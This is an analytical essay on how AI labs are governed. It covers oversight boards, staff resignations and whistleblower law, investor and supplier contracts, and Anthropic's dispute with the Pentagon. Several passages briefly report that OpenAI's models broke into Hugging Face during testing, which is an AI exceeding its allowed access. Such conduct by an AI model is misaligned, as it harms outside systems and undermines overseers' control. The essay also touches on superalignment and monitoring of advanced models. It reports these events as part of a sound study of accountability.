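The first serious conflict came in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American state pension funds sold their Unilever shares or cut back their business with the companies, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. Unilever then sold the local rights to the brand to an Israeli businessman. Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue, but Unilever replied that the deal had already closed (Fortune, 2022). A settlement that December left the sale in place, but Unilever promised to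 respect the board's authority and to pay for charitable work, including support for Palestinian farmers.

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024. They accused it of blocking statements about Gaza and criticism of Donald Trump, and of removing a chief executive who had cooperated with them. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

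While the case was under way, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which set a nine-year term limit for directors and applied it retroactively. That pushed out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By January 2026 six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)). Magnum says that the directors became ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights. If a court accepts this, the old protection against removal was weak, because the owner could change who was eligible to serve.

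On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the suit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's nor its charitable foundation could sue on the company's behalf. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the board's powers "are limited and outlined exhaustively" and do not include that right. He acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board. The directors' lawyers had argued that this reading would make the board's rights illusory, because enforcing them would depend on Unilever policing itself. Their argument seems right in practice, because although Ben & Jerry's can still sue in principle, its owner controls it.

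The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over payments they say Unilever missed (Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026)). No further major ruling had come by early December.

Magnum acted before the rest of the case was resolved. Within days, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The foundation had already said in July that its operations were at risk because its funding had stopped, though Magnum called itself "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). In late October, the founders were still trying to separate Ben & Jerry's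 from Magnum.

Magnum also accuses Mittal of being abusive and fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal has sued for defamation and says the companies set out to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. Whoever is right, the dispute shows a weakness in boards that choose their own successors. If such a board behaves badly, someone needs the power to correct it, and at Ben & Jerry's the obvious candidate was the owner the board was supposed to restrain.

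### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta must respond to the board's wider recommendations within 60 days but generally doesn't have to follow them. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the board issued more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them. That is a respectable share, but it counts a clearer notice to users the same as a costly change of policy.

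The Oversight Board's first big test was Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension that May but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended. Facebook responded by setting a term of two years. But it refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including ones about how Facebook's design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The board could still rule on the suspension, but it had no way to investigate the product itself.

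The Oversight Board also can't stop Meta from changing its general policies. When Meta decided in January 2025 to end its American fact-checking programme, the board could criticise the decision but not reverse it. An AI company could copy this design and let an outside panel rule on whether a particular release complied with its safety framework, but the panel couldn't stop the company from rewriting the framework before the release.

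Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already put in, but it can decide not to add more. Meta cut the board's funding in 2026 and reportedly planned further cuts, according to TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). In May it added $13 million to keep the board running through 2028. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* presents this as a renewed commitment, but Meta has not publicly promised any money after 2028. A board that needs another payment in two years has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if none of its members consciously acts on it.

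### Which protections held?

| Case | Legal power | Money and information | First serious conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | Alphabet, as owner | Alphabet paid; the lab's managers knew the research best | Alphabet refused independence |
| Google's council | Google | Google controlled both | Google dissolved it after staff protests |
| xAI | Its owners | Its owners and managers controlled both | None known before it dropped its status |
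| Novo Nordisk | The Foundation, through its votes | The Foundation had its own wealth and an observer on the board | Seven directors left |
| Ben & Jerry's | The owner held the shares; the board had rights under a contract | The owner controlled the money and appointed the chief executive | Unilever sold the disputed rights anyway |
| Oversight Board | Meta, except over individual posts | Meta funds the trust and can decline to answer questions | Facebook followed the ruling but withheld some answers |

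Votes decided the conflicts at DeepMind, Novo Nordisk and Ben & Jerry's. This is encouraging for the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust, which have votes rather than just an owner's promise to respect their views. But none of these cases involved a mission's guardians using their votes to stop a hugely profitable product. Voting power can be effective against a board, but these cases don't show whether its holders will use it at great financial cost to themselves.

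Ben & Jerry's also shows the risk of relying on rules that someone else can rewrite. Its board had detailed rights that mattered for 20 years but failed once the owner cared enough to test them. The failure became almost complete around a change of ownership. Such a change often brings new documents and new managers who never made the original promise, so stock market listings at AI companies deserve the same suspicion. California's attorney general, however, can take OpenAI to court without anyone's permission, which the Ben & Jerry's board could not do on its company's behalf.

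Money the owner has already handed over also offers better protection than a promise of regular payments. Meta's trust kept the Oversight Board going through a period of cuts, while the Ben & Jerry's foundation, which relied on regular payments, was in trouble within months. But these are only two cases, and famous disputes are a poor sample of all such arrangements because boards that quietly settle their disagreements with an owner rarely make the news.

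### How AI companies differ

AI companies move faster than any of these structures. Castel's ruling on who could sue came 21 months after the suit began. A developer could release five or six major models in that time. Even Novo Nordisk's quick change of board took 24 days, long enough for a company to launch a model and gain millions of users. An overseer who relies on replacing directors or going to court may therefore act too late.

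OpenAI and Anthropic also need far more outside money than Denmark's foundation-owned companies. Those companies borrow little, and many have presumably been able to grow from their own profits, which the two AI developers could not do. Novo Nordisk's example suggests that a foundation can keep control after selling most of the shares, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake is about the same size as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's. But Novo Nordisk was already established and profitable when Wegovy's sales slowed. If an AI developer depends on its next round of funding, investors have power over it whatever its share structure, because they can refuse to invest.

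AI companies differ from Ben & Jerry's most in what is at stake. If the former Ben & Jerry's directors win their remaining claims, a court can order the missing payments, but no court could undo an attack carried out with a stolen or carelessly released model. The Ben & Jerry's board also knew at once when Unilever blocked a statement, whereas an AI company's overseers might not learn for months that staff had skipped a test or misread its results.

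## Why does a lab's credibility with its own staff matter?

When an AI company skips a safety test, the employees who should have run it are usually the first to know. Directors, auditors and regulators mostly depend on those employees to tell them. Good researchers are also scarce, and rival labs would quickly hire many of them. Some took the job because they believed in the mission, and if they stop believing the company is serious about it, they can leave and tell the public why.

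In the earlier arithmetic, a company keeps a promise only if the expected penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. Staff can raise both the chance of detection and the penalty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company would gain $3 billion by breaking a promise, that outsiders have a 20% chance of noticing, and that the penalty would be $4 billion. The expected loss is $0.8 billion, so the company breaks its promise. If employees are free to speak, the chance of detection might rise to 60%. If resignations would also add $2 billion in delays to the penalty, the expected loss becomes 60% of $6 billion, or $3.6 billion, and the company keeps its promise.

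### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard account of this kind of pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more likely to complain first. Managers listen to complaints partly because the person complaining might otherwise leave. But when leaving is very easy, those who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman's example was a low-quality state school, where the most demanding parents move their children to private schools.

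Two of Hirschman's other points fit AI companies closely. A researcher who quits a lab still has to live in a world with that lab's models, unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car, and so has a reason to keep speaking out after leaving. Hirschman also noticed that when an organisation is doing public harm, loyal members may find it harder to leave as things get worse, because they become more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst.

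### The superalignment promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems under human control when they are much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. That was much more precise than most statements about safety, but only people inside OpenAI could see whether the team received the computing power.

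Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike publicly explained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI promised it. Altman replied, agreeing with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and saying it was committed to doing it. His reply did not mention how much computing power the team had received.

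OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team when Leike left. A Gizmodo timeline lists later departures from similar posts. Miles Brundage, who led work on preparing for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left a year later. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, apparently the superalignment team's successor, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam resigned in July, a few days before news that Johannes Heidecke, who ran several safety teams, was leaving too.

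A list like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because technology companies often reorganise and the work may have continued in other departments. But after OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, nobody's job gave them a claim to the 20% any more.

### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

A resignation can inform the public only if the person resigning is free to talk. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

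Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

The provision could silence people even if OpenAI never used it. A former employee with $2 million in equity who saw a 10% chance of losing it over one critical remark would face an expected loss of $200,000, more than most people would give up to make it. Until the agreements became public, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they feared losing their equity.

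Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged that some severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company. He said Anthropic would not enforce those promises against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

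The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of how they handle risk, and to support a culture of open criticism. It also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Its most contentious request was that companies not punish staff who reveal confidential information about risks to the public after other channels have failed. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would misjudge when those channels had failed, and a leak can help rivals or hackers. But if the company alone decides whether a concern has been fairly heard, staff have no recourse when it refuses to listen.

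OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline. The letter did not itself change any law, but later legislation adopted parts of it.

### Two resignations in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). On 8 September 2026 he quit the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the AI race, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making decisions about this technology alone.

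Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied publicly, speaking only for himself. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". It is unusual for a company's specialist to agree with most of a critic's case the day after the critic resigns. Hubinger did so and kept his job, which is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates open disagreement. Because he is an expert on the problem, his agreement is also evidence that the danger is real.

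Coxon gave up money to leave Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and that his equity would have vested after six. He also still held equity in OpenAI, and his criticism could only lower its value. His sincerity is therefore hard to doubt, much as a company's is when it makes a costly commitment. But he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. His resignation is evidence of how he expects pressure to affect the company, not that it has broken a promise.

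David Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI usually releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). He wanted labs to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

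OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That claim had some support, because OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But this example doesn't answer Robinson's objection, because a company that catches one bad model before launch may still be running dangerous tests in the months before, as OpenAI was when its models broke into Hugging Face.

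According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thinks the trouble lies in the culture, not in a missing rule. He did not accuse anyone of breaking a particular rule. Outsiders can't easily check a complaint about culture, and a regulator would struggle to act on one. Culture may still be the most useful thing a departing employee can report on, since safety frameworks and published test results don't reveal it.

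These departures were part of a longer series. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent public exits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. One of those who left was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who posted a two-page letter with footnotes.

### Three dismissals

Also in early October, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers disagreed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the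 Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure advanced models can still be monitored, and the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has not specified what information the three mishandled. A lab must protect some secrets, including ones that would help an attacker. Achiam, by then a former employee, argued that the type of information was crucial to judging whether such a damaging step was justified, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on Robinson's resignation.

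The dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The three wrote to the company's safety oversight groups that its messages about the case had made staff less willing to speak freely. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably be overly cautious, and may tell an outside evaluator less than the company officially allows. OpenAI agreed in November to let METR and three other groups place assessors inside the company, and those assessors will learn much less if staff are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI could reduce that fear, without reopening the case, by publishing a clear rule on what employees may tell an assessor.

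### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an appeal asking people at the leading labs who put safety first to leave. He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that an American company must win because otherwise China or a less moral competitor will, since he thinks none of them is ready to build such systems safely.

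Bengio drew partly on his own experience, writing that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that the work he loved could do no harm. Someone with a fascinating job and valuable shares should probably take his warning seriously. He also quoted Coxon, who described those who stay as having accepted that the race will happen and trying to do their own part as safely as they can. Hirschman predicted much the same of loyal members of a harmful organisation.

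Bengio granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. He also had an interest in whether lab staff stay, because he was recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he runs that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

The case for staying at a lab depends heavily on who would replace the person who leaves. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Overseers also need worried people inside the lab. In 2023, OpenAI's board learned most of what it knew about Altman from two senior executives. Before the Hugging Face attack, a more anxious colleague might have called for a halt when the warning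 signs appeared.

But this argument can justify staying through almost anything. It is more convincing from someone who can name a decision they changed, or who has decided in advance what would make them resign. Staff also have more influence when they leave together. A company can replace one researcher, but it might have to delay a launch if half of its safety team left in the same week. The staff who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 could act together because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, which no nonprofit can do on that scale.

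Benton took a course between the two, leaving Anthropic for METR because he thinks political support for slowing down will not come while the public cannot see what is happening inside the labs. He brings an insider's knowledge to an organization that does not sell models. For someone with the right skills, this seems the most useful way to leave, as long as companies keep giving such organizations access.

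### What the law protects

A company can set up internal channels for complaints even if no law requires it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But the company runs these channels, so an employee who distrusts its leaders has little reason to use them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds legal protection for whistleblowers. A developer of frontier models may not punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. They can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone at the company with authority over them or authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors of the reports at least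 quarterly. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The protection is narrower than the one proposed in the "right to warn" letter. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson would probably have qualified, but Coxon, who worked on the initial training of models, probably would not have. Other California law does protect any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the government. The protection also does not cover talking to a journalist or, it seems, to an outside evaluator such as METR. Even a well-founded warning that a company's culture is too hurried may not count as reporting a specific danger.

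A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, but it had not become law by the end of the year. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial danger from AI, even if the failure broke no law. Someone fired for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Anthropic's listing has meanwhile given its staff the protection of an older federal law, which forbids listed companies to punish employees who report suspected securities fraud. An employee who thought Anthropic was misleading investors about safety could rely on this law, but one with a purely moral objection could not.

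### Do staff really guard the mission?

Employees of these companies are also investors. An Anthropic engineer with 50,000 shares, worth about $4.2 million at the offer price, would lose about $415,000 on paper if a delayed launch cut the share price by 10%. Staff with that much at stake may press for caution less often than their principles suggest. In 2023, almost all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against a board that existed to protect the mission. People who resign have a similar conflict of interest. Some commenters on Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves a lab for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. That seems fair, although a rich person's warning can still be correct.

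Departures also change who remains. Suppose a safety team has 100 members, 40 of whom would object to a rushed launch. Each year a quarter of these critics and a tenth of the others leave, and the company fills the vacancies with people in the original proportions. The number of critics falls to about 36 after one year and eventually settles at about 21. Internal objection falls by roughly half, even though the company has dismissed no one and hired fairly. If the departures also discourage applicants with similar concerns, the number will fall further.

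The available retention figures are not enough to determine how far this has happened. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. He suspected that many shared his view that the company was not ready for what it was building, but could not speak for all of them. OpenAI did not comment. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way.

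Those numbers are equally consistent with staff finding Anthropic's mission more credible and with staff expecting its shares to rise faster. They cover all staff, and safety researchers are a small part of that group. They also predate the events of 2026. Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, but that mostly reflects how fast the company has grown.

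An annual anonymous survey run by an outside body would be more informative. It could ask whether staff have seen the company break a safety commitment, and whether they would feel safe reporting one. Employees who own shares might still give flattering answers, so the most useful results would be a gap between the safety teams' answers and everyone else's, or a sudden change from one year to the next.

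## Why do investors, customers and governments care how a lab is governed?

Employees could bring OpenAI close to collapse in 2023 because it could not operate without them. AI developers also depend on investors, computing suppliers, customers and governments. Each stands to lose something different if a lab behaves unpredictably, and some would prefer that the mission never interfered with their interests.

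| Partner | What it risks | What it wants to be sure of | What it can do if disappointed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | Their money | Returns, predictable control and a way to sell | Sell, or refuse to invest again |
| Suppliers of chips and computing power | Capacity built for one customer | Payment, whether or not the lab uses the capacity | Withhold financing, or cancel where the contract allows it |
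| Customers | Confidential data, and work that relies on the model | Reliability, care with data and stable terms | Switch to a rival |
| Governments | Public safety and military operations | Access, information and obedience to the law | Cancel contracts, regulate or punish |
| Rival labs | Falling behind if they slow down alone | That the others will slow down too | Speed up |

### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI

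Investors can accept a mission if they know in advance what it might cost them. Before October 2025, Microsoft did not know this, because OpenAI alone could decide when it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fortune (2025) describes that decision as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft had committed $13 billion in all and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

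Since the restructuring, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 even if the panel verifies AGI, but its right to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030, or earlier if AGI arrives first. Microsoft may also now pursue AGI on its own or with other partners, according to Windows Central. In return, it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

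The new terms made OpenAI's promises to Microsoft more believable, partly by taking a power away from the nonprofit's side. That power may not have been very useful for safety. It was all or nothing, and because OpenAI had an obvious commercial motive to use it, outsiders would have struggled to tell a sincere declaration from a negotiating tactic.

The two companies have since loosened their ties. In April 2026 they revised their agreement to let OpenAI offer its models on other platforms, according to the Chinese business report *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026). The report also estimates that OpenAI may have supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft therefore has a lot to lose if OpenAI does badly.

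Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in both labs. An investor that owns part of two rivals may not care much which one launches first. But Microsoft and Amazon also sell computing power to the labs, so they would lose business if the whole industry slowed down.

### Owners without votes

Some of Anthropic's investors hold non-voting Class N stock, which gives them returns and a way to sell, but no control. After the November listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% in this stock, before a small dilution. Seven suppliers, including Google, bought $26 billion of it alongside the public offering, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. The stock generally converts into voting shares when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

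Amazon has had a good financial reason to accept this. It lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 through notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, while the public paid $83 a share. Converting the remaining notes would raise its stake to 23.8%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The agreements cap Amazon at 12% and Google at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap, and Amazon is already above 12%.

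Contracts may give suppliers some of the influence that their shares do not. The table combines figures from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and Rijo.

| Supplier | Non-voting stake | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 13.4% | Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion; it can draw up to $10 billion more in financing, subject to revenue targets and other conditions |
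| Amazon | 14.6% | Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion; it can draw up to $15 billion more as it meets targets for computing capacity |
| Microsoft | Bought shares in the private sale | Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion |
| Broadcom | Bought about $1 billion of shares | Up to $42 billion in notes that pay Anthropic's chip rent, at 9% interest, or 13% in a "Breach Period" |
| AMD | Bought $2.5 billion of shares | Up to $2.5 billion more investment as its chips reach delivery milestones |

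Anthropic owes the three minimum sums, which total $276.2 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. It can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach.

About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That averages $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons, it would lose sales and still owe the money. The listing left it with about $117 billion, enough to cover payments at that rate for about 20 months. Anthropic therefore seems able to afford a delay of a few weeks, but might not be able to afford a pause of several years.

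The terms of Google's financing are the most worrying of these for anyone who wants Anthropic to be able to slow down. Google can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, and Anthropic is most likely to miss them when it has just given up revenue. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but outsiders cannot judge how close it might come to missing them because the targets are blacked out in the published contracts.

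One of Anthropic's large suppliers, Elon Musk's AI business SpaceXAI, is also a rival. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with it, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk could therefore take away much of Anthropic's computing power, though his own company would lose about $3.1 billion a month in revenue.

Zinner points out that a supplier with such rights has not necessarily used them to pressure Anthropic. Suppliers can't choose who decides whether to release a model, but they may not need to apply pressure, because Anthropic's managers know what a long delay would cost under the contracts they signed.

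### Does the stock market put a price on a mission?

When Anthropic began going public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. On 17 November Anthropic warned buyers of its "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. It sold the shares at $83, and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

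So the price rose above the estimated range despite any buyers the structure scared off. Nobody knows whether investors would have paid more for an ordinary company with the same products. Analysts can sometimes estimate what votes are worth by comparing the prices of a company's voting and non-voting shares, but Anthropic's non-voting shares usually convert when sold, so the two kinds don't trade side by side. Even if they did, the comparison would measure the value of control, not of the mission. Outsiders would learn more from how the share price responded to a costly safety decision.

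Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic probably thought investors would not pay extra for that willingness.

### Do customers buy governance?

A bank that builds Claude into its fraud checks wants the model to work every day, Anthropic to protect the bank's records, and the terms of use to stay the same. It might care about Anthropic's governance as a sign of whether those things will last. There is little direct evidence that governance affects what customers buy.

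Altman said OpenAI lost no customers in the crisis of November 2023. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in mid-2026, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*, after the Pentagon had spent months calling the company a security risk. Some customers may have admired Anthropic's stand, but revenue could have grown as much even if most of them were indifferent to it.

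Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though revenue still rose by 45% in three months. Mowshowitz blames how well its models work in practice compared with rivals', and also mentions data retention problems with its Fable model. Customers can see both problems, but few will ever find out who elects the board. So if governance affects sales, it probably does so indirectly, through the quality of the product and the contract.

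### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025. The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

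On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the later court opinion. The exclusion went well beyond cancelling a contract, because it also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

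The government has a serious case. Congress and the courts determine what the armed forces may lawfully do, and officials who answer to an elected president decide how to do it. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions gives its unelected executives a say over military operations. The department had asked for lawful uses only. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary sympathetic to the government, Eastman (2026) argues that the central point is the Pentagon's freedom not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

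The government's worry is stronger with AI because the developer trains each new version of its model and decides what it will refuse to do, whereas a company that sells a tank can't easily change how it behaves afterwards. The buyer may not discover a new refusal until the middle of an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument for the majority, writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Ending Anthropic's contract would not have removed the risk, since contractors could bring Claude back into the department's systems.

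Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern different laws.

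Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

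The government's argument is a convincing reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for labeling an American company a security risk over a contract dispute, especially if other suppliers conclude that saying no to the government is dangerous.

Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general standard, and limits that depend on existing law and policy may weaken when a government changes either. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply regardless of what the law allowed. Which approach is better depends on whether one worries more about governments misusing AI or companies overruling governments.

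The dispute is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a loss to keep a stated principle. The principle was specific enough for everyone to see whether they had kept it, unlike a promise to be "responsible". The contract was small, at less than 0.5% of the annual revenue rate that Anthropic reached a few months later, but nobody could know in February how far the government would go. Still, accepting a loss of that size doesn't show that the company would give up tens of billions. The episode also didn't test the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would have mattered most if Amodei had wanted to give in.

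### Why rivals must believe one another

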